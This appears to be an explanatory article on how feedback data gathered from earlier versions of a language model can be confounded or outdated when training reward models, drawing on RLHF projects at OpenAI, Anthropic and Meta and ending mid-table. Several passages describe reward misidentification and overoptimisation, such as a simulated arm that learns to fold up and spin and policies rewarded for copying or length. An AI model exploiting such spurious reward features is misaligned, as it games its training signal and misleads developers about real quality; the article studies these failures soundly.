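# Confounding in feedback data collected from earlier versions of a model

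## How is feedback on a language model collected, and what is learned from it?

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's judgements of text that a model has written. Much of that text comes from earlier versions of the model, but developers use the judgements to train a later one. Confounding can cause errors in this training. It occurs when something influences both which text people see and how they judge it, so a difference in ratings may not come from a difference in the text. For instance, if stricter people happened to rate the newer version, its writing will look worse than it is.

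The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of post-training, the steps that turn a model trained to continue internet text into a usable assistant. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. They use RLHF for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story holds the reader's attention.

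### The feedback cycle

A developer starts with a model that already follows instructions and gives it a prompt, which is the user's request and any earlier conversation. The model picks its words at random according to learned probabilities, so the same prompt yields different responses on different tries. A person reads two or more of these responses and picks the best. After thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for responses that people would probably favour.

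The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one in place of a person, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This saves a great deal of human labour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran 2 million responses through this stage using at most about 60,000 human choices. After training, the developer samples responses from the improved model, collects judgements of them, and repeats the process.

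Reinforcement learning researchers call a language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The logging policy is the model version that produced the responses in a feedback dataset. The target policy is the version the developer wants to train or evaluate with that dataset. The two can start as the same model, but the first training step on the new data changes the target policy.

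Developers rarely let the target drift freely. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, ρ the original model, π the policy in training, and β a number that sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from ρ. The penalty lowers the reward by 2.3β for a response that is ten times more likely under π than under ρ. It helps keep the text coherent, and it keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can still score sensibly.

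Judgements come in two main forms. Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. Pointwise feedback is a judgement of a single response, such as a thumbs-up. Users of chat products continually give pointwise feedback, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a model update that added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Paid raters more often compare responses. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

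### From choices to scores

Even comparisons are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days with their earlier answers hidden, and they made the same choice 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, so the true rate could be ten points higher or lower, but other teams had the same problem. When members of Ziegler's team picked the best of four responses themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

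A reward model therefore predicts the probability of a choice. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning contests between pairs into scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose a. It predicts 50 if the scores are equal and about 95 if a's score is 3 higher.

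In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for scores that make those choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and the algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the total. With the scores above, each choice of a adds 0.31 to the total and each choice of b adds 1.31. If 73 raters in 100 pick a, the total is smallest when the two scores are about 1 apart. Disagreement among raters is therefore not a problem in itself, because the rate of disagreement determines the gap between the scores. The estimate of that gap becomes more precise with more comparisons.

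The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Since both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, even adding a different amount for each prompt would fit the recorded choices just as well. Comparisons therefore carry no direct information about whether the responses to one prompt are better than the responses to another. An advantage of comparisons over thumbs-up data is that a rater's generosity cancels out, because it raises both responses equally.

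The scores summarise what raters choose, which is not always what the developer intended. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the trained policy mostly copied whole sentences from the article. They suspected that some raters had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A reward model fitted to such choices will also favour copying, however many choices there are.

### Who wrote the rated responses

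Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, collected feedback in two ways. In the offline version, every rated response came from the original model, and the team trained the reward model once. In the online version, they kept sampling responses from the policy as it changed. They trained the reward model before the policy's training began and retrained it 19 times during that training, each time on all the choices collected so far. They worried about distribution shift, a difference between the responses a reward model was trained on and those it has to score.

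The extra work of collecting feedback online improved the results on one task but not on others. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, they preferred the two about equally. The researchers guessed that style takes very little data to learn. They also had no estimate of how much the style results vary between training runs, so they could have missed a modest difference.

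At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. The conversation then went on from the chosen one, so the model version had a hand in the later prompts too. Their data fall into three parts according to what wrote the responses:

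| Part | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early model with no training on human feedback | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The early model again, usually with the best of 16 drafts picked by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

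The last column covers the harmfulness task, in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the worse of two responses. Nearly all of their judgements were of the early model's unfiltered output, and none were of the RLHF models' output. Anyone who pooled the whole dataset and compared model versions would partly be comparing tasks.

The workforce also changed. Early on, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. The team then chose which workers to keep and hired others. Bai and colleagues warn that the quality of the workers probably improved over the project, and that this makes it harder to judge online training. They ran a controlled experiment with dataset size held fixed. This rules out dataset size as the reason online training gave better results, but it doesn't rule out the change in workers.

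Meta collected feedback on a larger scale for Llama 2, a model it released in 2023. It gathered over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 and the last with 249,356. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two different model variants. Meta collected new comparisons before each round of tuning because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained on. The prompts and annotators also changed between batches. Meta told annotators to keep their prompts simple at first and make them harder later. It added more annotators over time, and the existing ones became more practised. As responses improved, the choices became closer, and a growing share of comparisons ended in the weakest category, "negligibly better" or unsure.

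For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds on much the same plan, again with responses from two different models for each prompt. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts more complex and aimed them at areas where the model lagged. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model. The reward model's data therefore came from a mixture of logging policies, each with prompts from its own period, while the data for direct preference optimisation came from models close to the one being trained.

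### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The cycle these older projects followed is still in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account, describing 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons of paired responses. To make a pair, the team sampled an alternative response from a pool of policies or had a model rewrite a response. They then discarded pairs that differed too much in features such as length or number of emojis. They also trained models to predict what users would do next. They eventually kept two of these, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

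For the reinforcement learning stage of that project, Nie and colleagues favoured prompts from user traffic on which the model's earlier responses had scored low or unevenly. This was sensible because it directed effort to the model's weak spots, but it also means the prompts are not a random sample of what users ask.

Many developers buy their comparisons. Lambert describes a vendor delivering them in weekly batches, and says a smaller contract of about half a million dollars might run for six weeks. Practitioners want "on-policy" data, which here loosely means that the responses come from the current family of models. Lambert thinks this matters a good deal but concedes that the need "is not well documented". Many teams now replace some or all of their human raters with AI ones, though outsiders do not know the proportions for the latest models. AI raters, like human ones, rate responses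 written by a particular model version.

Very little of this material is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and that the leading companies treat such data as a competitive advantage. The closest available is a series of datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides 40,476 comparisons and describes how they were collected. More than 6,400 annotators took part, with three to five judging each pair, and the responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. The dataset is carefully documented, but it covers different models at one date. Studying confounding by version requires data from successive versions of one model, with dates, prompts and raters recorded.

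Companies' own statements are more general. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card published with Claude 4 on data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who opted in. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, reproduces a clause about workers who help through "preference selection" from the card for the later Claude Opus 4.8. Such passages confirm that people still compare responses, but they do not specify which model version wrote the responses or how the company matched raters to prompts.

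### The vocabulary of cause and effect

We need a few terms from causal inference to describe exactly what could go wrong with such data, and a simple example can introduce them. A commuter takes the bus or cycles to work each morning and records in a diary how many minutes the trip took. She wants to know which is faster.

Every morning has two potential outcomes: the time the trip would take by bus and the time it would take by bicycle. She observes only one of them. Suppose the bus is 5 minutes faster in any weather. On dry days the bus takes 25 minutes and the bicycle takes 30. On rainy days, when traffic is slow and the paths are slippery, the bus takes 40 minutes and the bicycle takes 45. She dislikes getting wet, so over 100 dry days and 100 rainy days, she takes the bus on 20 of the dry days and 90 of the rainy ones.

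The bus trips in her diary then average 37.3 minutes and the bicycle trips 31.7. The bus looks more than 5 minutes slower, although it was faster every day. Rain is a confounder because it influenced both which vehicle she took and how long the trip lasted. Another ten years of the same diary would make the averages very precise, but the bus would still wrongly look slower.

If she randomised her choice by tossing a coin each morning, her bus and bicycle trips would have a similar mix of weather, and the averages would come out near 32.5 for the bus and 37.5 for the bicycle. If she can't randomise, she can use the propensity, which is the probability that a case received the treatment it did, given what is known about it. For a bus trip, it is 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. She can use these numbers to give extra weight to the rare dry-day bus trips and rainy-day bicycle trips, so that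 the two groups have the same mix of weather.

Weighting works only if the diary includes such trips. The general condition, called overlap, is that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each treatment. If she never cycles on icy mornings, the diary has no information about cycling on ice, and weighting her other trips can't provide it.

In feedback data, the treatment is the response rather than the vehicle, and the outcome is the judgement rather than the minutes. The potential outcomes are the judgements a rater would give to each response the model might have written, and the dataset holds one or two of them. The changing workforce at Anthropic is a possible confounder, because different raters judged the newer models. The industry already uses randomisation. For example, Nie and colleagues randomly assigned users to the new version or the current one, typically with 10% of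 traffic in each group, and compared the groups over a week. Such a test can show whether the new version as a whole does better with users, but it does not give the separate score for each response that training requires. In the simplest case, the propensity of a response is the probability that the logging policy produced it. Overlap fails wherever the target policy produces a kind of response that the logging policy never would.

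## When is data from an earlier model confounded, and when is it only out of date?

Feedback on an old model is not biased just because the model is old. Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of prompts, the old model answers each one with a random draw that depends on the prompt alone, and a lottery decides which rater judges the response. A causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, represents this arrangement as follows:

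model version → response → judgement

prompt → response, and prompt → judgement

rater → judgement

The prompt is a confounder, because it has arrows to both the response and the judgement. But the developer has the prompt on record and can compare responses to the same prompt. Among those, only luck decides which response a given rater sees. It follows that

E[J | x, y] = E[J(y) | x]

The left side is the average judgement in the log for response y to prompt x. The right side is the average judgement the whole pool of raters would give if they all saw y. The model version appears on neither side, so if a later model writes the same response to the same prompt, the old judgements still apply to it.

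The logging policy does determine how many examples of each kind of response the log contains. Suppose the old model includes a worked example in one response out of 1,000, and the new model includes one in half of its responses. Ten thousand ratings of the old model then cover about ten worked examples. If the true approval rate for these responses is 70%, an estimate from ten ratings has a standard error of 14 points, so it could easily come out at 55% or 85%. This problem is called thin overlap, and it is the usual result of distribution shift. The estimate is imprecise but unbiased, and more ratings of the old model would slowly improve it.

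Out-of-date data can still cause serious errors in a reward model. If the old model never writes worked examples, its log contains no evidence about them, and the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model that is too simple to fit every response will fit the common ones best, which can leave it consistently wrong about the rare ones. In both cases the developer needs more ratings of the missing or rare responses but can keep using the old ratings, whereas confounded ratings are themselves misleading.

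### When prompts get harder as the model improves

The easiest way to confound a feedback log is to change the prompts at the same time as the model, as Meta did for Llama 3. A developer collecting thumbs-up ratings might likewise make the prompts harder when the model changes.

| | Approval on easy prompts | Approval on hard prompts | Share of easy prompts in the log | Approval in the log | Approval on an even mix |
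|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| New model | 90% | 50% | 20% | 58% | 70% |

The new model is 10 points better on easy prompts and 10 points better on hard ones, yet it looks 14 points worse in the log. The stage of the project is a common cause of model version and judgement. It affects which model version writes the response being judged, and it also affects the difficulty of the prompts, which in turn affects the judgement. With 10,000 ratings of each model, the standard error of the 14-point gap is about 0.7 points, so the developer would be very sure, and wrong, that the new model is worse.

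A pointwise reward model trained on this log isn't given the model version, but it can detect the version from the style of the response. Suppose the new model opens every response with a one-line summary, the old model never does, and raters don't care. A reward model that ignored the prompt would predict 58% approval for responses with a summary and 72% for those without. That is a penalty of 0.62 for the summary in log-odds, the scale used for Bradley–Terry scores. Reinforcement learning would then steer the policy away from summaries and every other trait typical of the new model, including whichever ones made it better.

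Real reward models do take the prompt as input. One that distinguished easy prompts from hard ones without error would correctly rate the new model higher on both, but even a fairly accurate one could get the ranking wrong. If it classified 75% of prompts correctly, approval among the prompts it classified as easy would be 77% for the old model and 67% for the new, and among those it classified as hard, 63% and 53%. At 90% accuracy, the new model would still be about a point behind in both groups. Recording the confounder is therefore not enough, because the reward model must also extract nearly all of the relevant information from it.

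### Causes missing from the log

Often the common cause is not in the prompt at all, or only partly. When users write their own prompts and rate the answers, the same personal traits influence both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts and lay users. Experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do:

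expertise → prompt → response → judgement

expertise → judgement

The response to any given prompt is still sampled at random, so an expert and a lay user who type the same prompt are equally likely to get jargon. The bias arises when the reward model generalizes from one prompt to another. Almost all ratings of jargon come from people who like it, so the reward model scores jargon highly, and the policy then uses it with everyone. This is less of a risk for a developer whose next model will serve the same people with the same questions than for one whose next model will serve new users.

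One way to remove the arrow from the user to the judgement is to have someone else judge the responses. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that most of the prompts came from people trying out an earlier version, while contractors ranked the responses. The drawback is that a contractor has to guess what the user wanted.

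Choosing the model is a more direct problem than choosing the prompt. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries generously. In their graph, a hidden state of the user has one arrow to the choice of model and another to the rating:

hidden state → model → response → judgement

hidden state → judgement

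Even a comparison of responses to the same prompt is biased here, because the people who saw the concise response are the ones who like concision. If the developer assigns models at random, the hidden state no longer affects which model a person gets.

Software, rather than the user, can choose which model responds. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a router that picked a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent. If a router uses only the recorded conversation, the developer can adjust for it. But the card also states that smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Heavy users would therefore have seen more of the smaller models, and they may well judge responses differently from other users, even in identical conversations. OpenAI also trained the router on signals such as preference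 rates, so earlier feedback influenced which model received which prompts later.

OpenAI has since removed that router for free users and those on the $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. But OpenAI's personal agents still choose a model for each task and can use several on the same one, Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*. When they use several, a single rating of the task covers the work of more than one model.

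Personal context can confound the data even when everyone uses the same model. An assistant that remembers from past chats that a user is a nurse may answer in technical terms, which a nurse is also likelier to appreciate. If the log contains only the latest prompt, occupation is a hidden common cause:

occupation → remembered context → response → judgement

occupation → judgement

Jin and Syrgkanis exclude this case by assuming that the user's hidden state has no effect on the output once the recorded input and the model are fixed. They consider this assumption natural for a system that keeps no memory between requests, but acknowledge that it fails in repeated or adaptive conversations. A developer can make it hold for a single response by logging everything the model received, including the remembered text.

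Paid raters bring a different problem, because the developer tells them what to value and may change its mind:

stage of the project → model version → response → judgement

stage of the project → rating instructions → judgement

The InstructGPT team revised its instructions as it learned what it wanted to measure. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Pooling the two sets of judgements would make blunt refusals appear to have improved over time. Nie and colleagues at Meta deliberately kept their guidelines nearly constant across batches, and they credit this for letting them combine labels from different periods without conflict. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no parallel batches with changing guidelines to compare against.

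Rating by choice has a different structure. Suppose 80% of the people who see a response are satisfied, but only 5% of satisfied people click a button, compared with 20% of dissatisfied ones. The two groups then produce equal numbers of clicks, and approval in the log is 50%. No common cause of response and judgement is involved:

response → satisfaction → decision to rate

The error is selection bias, which comes from looking only at the cases that someone rated. Assigning responses at random does not prevent it, because people decide whether to rate a response after they have seen it. Developers can also introduce selection bias when they filter the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained on pairs where the rater found one response "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs with closer ratings. The remaining choices are clearer, but a Bradley–Terry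 model fitted to them will tend to exaggerate the gaps between scores, because the discarded pairs were the evidence that some gaps are small.

### The conditions for a causal reading

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state general conditions under which we can infer from a preference log what people would prefer. They define the treatment as the prompt x together with both responses, y and y′. For each person, L(x; y, y′) is 1 if that person would choose y when given this combination and 0 if they would choose y′. X, Y, Y′ and L are the prompt, responses and choice actually recorded.

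Their consistency condition, L = L(X; Y, Y′), means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make when given the recorded texts. It fails if the log omits part of what the person experienced. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports such a case on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. When a model had already answered a prompt, the site chose at random whether to show the visitor a new response word by word or a stored one all at once. Across 265 texts shown in both ways, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once.

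A log that contains only the text would not show whether a response appeared instantly from storage or more slowly. If one model version's responses came from storage more often, that version would look worse for a reason unrelated to its writing. Asking voters for their reasons would not have exposed the problem, because they described the instant version as less complete and more often incorrect.

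Unconfoundedness means that the choices a person would make if shown each combination are statistically independent of which combination that person received. The recorded choices still depend on the responses. The medical example violates this condition because people who would choose jargon receive more of it. If the log includes the trait responsible, such as expertise, the condition only has to hold among people who share that trait.

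Positivity is the overlap condition, applied here to every combination of prompt and responses. Given all three conditions, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The proof starts from unconfoundedness, which implies that the people who received x, y and y′ would on average choose as the whole population would. Positivity guarantees that such people exist, and consistency means that their recorded choices are the ones they would make if given x, y and y′. The share who chose y therefore estimates the share of the whole population who would choose it. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that share into the difference in reward between y and y′, but not into absolute rewards.

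Taken literally, positivity is of little use for text, because nearly every response in a log occurs only once and the developer cares about the responses that the next model will write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a text influences the reward only through a limited set of features, such as its topic, accuracy and tone. They call this assumption latent sufficiency. Positivity then only has to hold for combinations of features, a weaker condition they call latent positivity. If an old model wrote formally about work and informally about everything else, the developer could never use its log to separate the effect of formality from that of topic. If the model sometimes wrote informally about work or formally about other topics, the developer could use those cases to predict how people would judge a response that nobody has rated.

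The theorem takes the right features as given, but a person or an algorithm still has to find them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar concede that this is much harder and that leaving out a relevant feature causes bias. In their experiments, reward models did little better than chance on pairings of prompt type and rater objective that never occurred in training. They also note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so data that doesn't meet one of them may still be usable with other assumptions.

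Data from an earlier model are only out of date if consistency and unconfoundedness hold and only positivity is weak or missing for the responses the new model writes. They are confounded if unconfoundedness fails, and then more data of the same kind will not help. A developer can check for confounding by having randomly assigned raters judge some of the old responses again under current conditions. If the new scores differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain, the old judgements depended on something besides the prompt and the response, though the check cannot identify what.

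### What a comparison cancels

Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids many of these problems. The rater's generosity cancels out, and so does the ease of the prompt, if the score that a rater has in mind is a simple sum:

score = quality of the response + ease of the prompt + generosity of the rater

In the example with easy and hard prompts, raters who saw the old and new models' responses side by side would prefer the new model's on both kinds of prompt. Changing the mix of prompts could change the size of the new model's lead but could not put it behind the old one. This holds even if no one records the difficulty of the prompts or knows that it matters.

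The cancellation requires the parts to be added. If the value of a feature depends on the prompt, it remains in the difference. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. They think such effects are the norm, which seems right, since most advice about good writing depends on what the writing is for.

Suppose the new model wins 70% of comparisons on hard prompts but only 40% on easy ones. If 80% of the prompts are hard, it wins 64% overall. If 80% are easy, it wins 46%. Each figure is correct only for its own mix of prompts. A reward model could avoid this problem by learning separate values for easy and hard prompts, but only if it can distinguish them and has enough comparisons of each. A change in the mix of raters can cause the same problem. Having a rater compare two answers removes the effect of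 the rater's overall generosity, but not of a preference for long answers. If raters with that preference gradually make up more of the workforce, long answers will seem to improve.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the ranking website Chatbot Arena, simulates the effect on a whole ranking, using four imaginary models and two tasks. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first task but only a 20% chance on the second. Over 2,000 contests, the mix moved from mostly the first task to mostly the second. When D dropped out halfway, the Bradley–Terry method ranked A and D too low and B and C too high, compared with the ranking in which all four models stayed. D's record came only from the period that suited it least. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that such distortions are possible but not how large they are in practice.

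Comparisons also have to connect the things a developer wants to rank. If an early batch contains only pairs of old responses and a later batch only pairs of new ones, the data cannot show whether the new responses are better than the old. In a Bradley–Terry model that gives each response its own score, adding 5 to the score of every new response leaves the predicted probability of every recorded choice unchanged. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) credits the statistician Maurice Kendall, in 1955, with the minimum requirement that a chain of comparisons link every item to every other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) likewise treats whether the scores can be recovered as a property of the network of comparisons.

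A reward model puts both batches on a single scale because it computes every score from the text with the same formula. This treats a feature as worth the same wherever it occurs, which is useful for features that vary within pairs, such as accuracy, because both batches then help to estimate their value. But if all new responses have headings and no old ones do, headings never differ within a pair, and the raters' choices provide no evidence of their value. The reward model will still assign headings a value, which will depend on its starting point and the details of its training, and reinforcement learning will act on that value. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about subject matter: if raters only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data provide no grounds for comparing a poem with code.

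For Llama 3, Meta paired responses from two different models, which reduces this problem within a round but doesn't connect one round to the next if both models are new each time. A developer can fix this with little extra work by including some of the old model's responses in each new batch and having raters compare them with new responses to the same prompts.

### Spurious features under the same name

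Researchers often use the word "confounding" for another problem, in which a reward model rewards a spurious feature of a response, one that accompanies what people want but isn't the reason they want it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives an example in which a simulated agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when it stops. In good runs the agent stops at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward it. An agent trained on that reward can score well by standing still anywhere.

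*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in simulated robots, including an arm that had to reach a target. The reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but an arm trained on it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The first arm had learned to fold up and spin. A formula generated all of the preferences, so no rater's taste or circumstances could have influenced both what was shown and how it was judged. The failure therefore came from a spurious feature rather than confounding by raters, combined with distribution shift once training moved the arm into behaviour that was absent from the data.

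In language models, the most commonly suspected confounder is length. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 responses with an ordinary reward model and found that longer ones tended to get higher scores. They call length a "confounding factor", but length is part of the response and cannot have caused the rater to see it. In their graph, it is a nuisance feature correlated with the features that matter. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise writes of "surface-feature confounding", although its diagram places length and formatting on the path from the response to the reward model's estimate.

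The usage is defensible if the question is how length alone affects a judgement. Length is then the treatment, and completeness, which tends to come with it, confounds its effect. But if the question is whether an old model's feedback is still valid, the treatment is the whole response, and the two problems need different remedies. Assigning prompts, models and raters at random removes confounding, but long answers will still tend to be the complete ones, so the reward model can still learn to reward one quality in place of the other. Conversely, a reward model unaffected by length would still undervalue the new model in the example with easy and hard prompts.

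Confounded data and outdated data can produce the same symptoms, because confounding can make a harmless feature predictive. The one-line summary in that example got a penalty only because it appeared mostly on hard prompts. A developer who notices such a penalty can have both models answer the same random sample of prompts and assign raters to the responses at random. If the penalty disappears, confounding by prompt difficulty or by rater was the likely cause. If it remains, raters may dislike summaries or something else that accompanies them. To find out which, the developer can add a summary to some responses, remove it from others, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and have raters compare the two versions of each response.

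## How much accuracy does a reward model lose when the model it scores has moved on?

A reward model can lose most of its advantage over guessing within a month. Nie and colleagues at Meta trained one on annotators' comparisons up to a batch dated 23 September 2024. It correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in that batch but only 57.2% of those in the next, dated 18 October, where guessing would get 50%. The drop could come from out-of-date data, confounding, or comparisons that had become harder for anyone to judge.

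### Why the best fit depends on the old model

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can reproduce people's judgements of every response. Training then settles on a compromise that favours the most common responses. Suppose a model answers a question in one of three styles: brief, step-by-step or chatty. There are three equally large groups of raters:

- Group 1 ranks brief first, step-by-step second and chatty third.
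- Group 2 ranks step-by-step first, chatty second and brief third.
- Group 3 ranks chatty first, brief second and step-by-step third.

Two thirds of all raters then prefer brief to step-by-step, two thirds prefer step-by-step to chatty, and two thirds prefer chatty to brief. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so the Bradley–Terry fit must get some of these preferences wrong, and the logging policy determines which. If 90% of the old model's responses are chatty and the rest are split evenly, the best-fitting scores predict that 24% of raters will choose brief over step-by-step, compared with the true 67%. If 90% are brief instead, the prediction is 64%.

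The mostly chatty log contains few direct comparisons between brief and step-by-step responses. Nearly all of their comparisons are with chatty responses, and step-by-step usually wins these while brief usually loses, so step-by-step gets the higher score. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this error. Neither log is confounded, though, because both have the same prompt and raters and contain all three styles.

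Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the general result. For every response y that the logging policy π can produce, the best-fitting scores satisfy

P(y beats π) = P_BT(y beats π)

The left side is the true probability that y beats a random response from π, and the right side is the same probability computed from the Bradley–Terry scores. The fit therefore gets each response's average win rate right, but it can be wrong about particular opponents. If one of those opponents becomes more common, the true and predicted averages diverge, and the old scores are no longer the best fit. So whenever the Bradley–Terry formula cannot capture people's preferences exactly, data from some other policy that writes the same responses in different proportions would produce a different reward model.

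In that proof, every response has its own score. A real reward model computes scores from the text, so it can be misspecified in another way. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses this case. With unlimited comparisons, training finds the best approximation to human judgement on the first policy's responses. Once reinforcement learning changes the policy, a different approximation would be better, and the old one can push the policy in the wrong direction. The paper uses this to explain overoptimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls, and proposes importance weighting as a remedy.

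A pairwise preference model avoids the problem in the three-style example. It takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that a person would choose the first, without giving either response a score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it would output 67% for brief against step-by-step, however rare that pairing was. Munos and colleagues conclude that a developer could keep such a model from one round to the next and add data, whereas a reward model has to be relearned.

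That conclusion holds only under ideal conditions. The result covers only pairs that the logging policy could have produced, and the researchers concede that a model with finite data or limited flexibility will still depend on where its data came from. The result also assumes that the raters are a random sample from a fixed population. If raters change between rounds, or if people who like jargon see most of the jargon, a pairwise model will be as biased as a reward model. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the advantage, which depends on how badly the Bradley–Terry formula fits real preferences. Nie and colleagues trained both kinds of model in Meta's project, which could have provided a test, but they published accuracy on later batches only for the kind that scores one response at a time.

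### When the comparisons get harder

Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that raters chose. It can fall because the responses have shifted, because the prompts or raters have changed, or because the two responses in each pair have become harder to tell apart. In the last case, the reward model itself may not have become any worse.

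Meta's work on Llama 2 in 2023 provides the numbers to show this. Annotators marked how strongly they preferred the chosen response, and Meta reported the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model for each level:

| Annotator's verdict | Reward model accuracy | Share in an early batch (invented) | Share in a late batch (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
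| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 35% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 35% |

With these shares, overall accuracy would fall from 68% to 62% even if the reward model's accuracy at each level were the same in both batches. Llama 2's data did shift in this direction, with near-ties becoming much more common as the model improved. A developer who tracks accuracy over time should therefore report it separately for each level.

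Meta also inferred that its prompts had become harder, because their reward scores fell from batch to batch. This is weaker evidence, since comparisons do not put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. Nie and colleagues had trouble when they also assumed that low scores meant hard prompts. Their reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, and when they selected the prompts with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many from role-play and romance.

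Anthropic's 2022 project also suggests that better responses are harder to compare, which is what the team concluded. Its final reward model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons between the early model's responses, 70% of those between responses an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several drafts, and 67% of those between responses from the later, RLHF-trained models. The reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so the later responses were not new to it. But the team had only 22,000 comparisons from the later models, about half as many as from either other source, so scarce data may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

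A developer can check whether a new batch of comparisons is hard by training a second reward model on data that includes part of the batch, then testing both the old and new reward models on the rest. If both do badly, the comparisons are probably hard, but if only the old one does, something about the responses, prompts or raters has changed.

### Meta's reward models on later batches

Nie and colleagues made nearly this comparison. They took four batches of annotations from late 2024, trained a reward model on everything collected up to the date of each batch, and tested each model on all four batches. In each cell below, the first figure is for static data, where annotators judged the last response in a recorded conversation. The second is for interactive data, where annotators chatted with the character themselves and judged every turn.

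| Training data up to | Accuracy on 23 Sept batch | On 18 Oct batch | On 18 Nov batch | On 29 Dec batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| 18 October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
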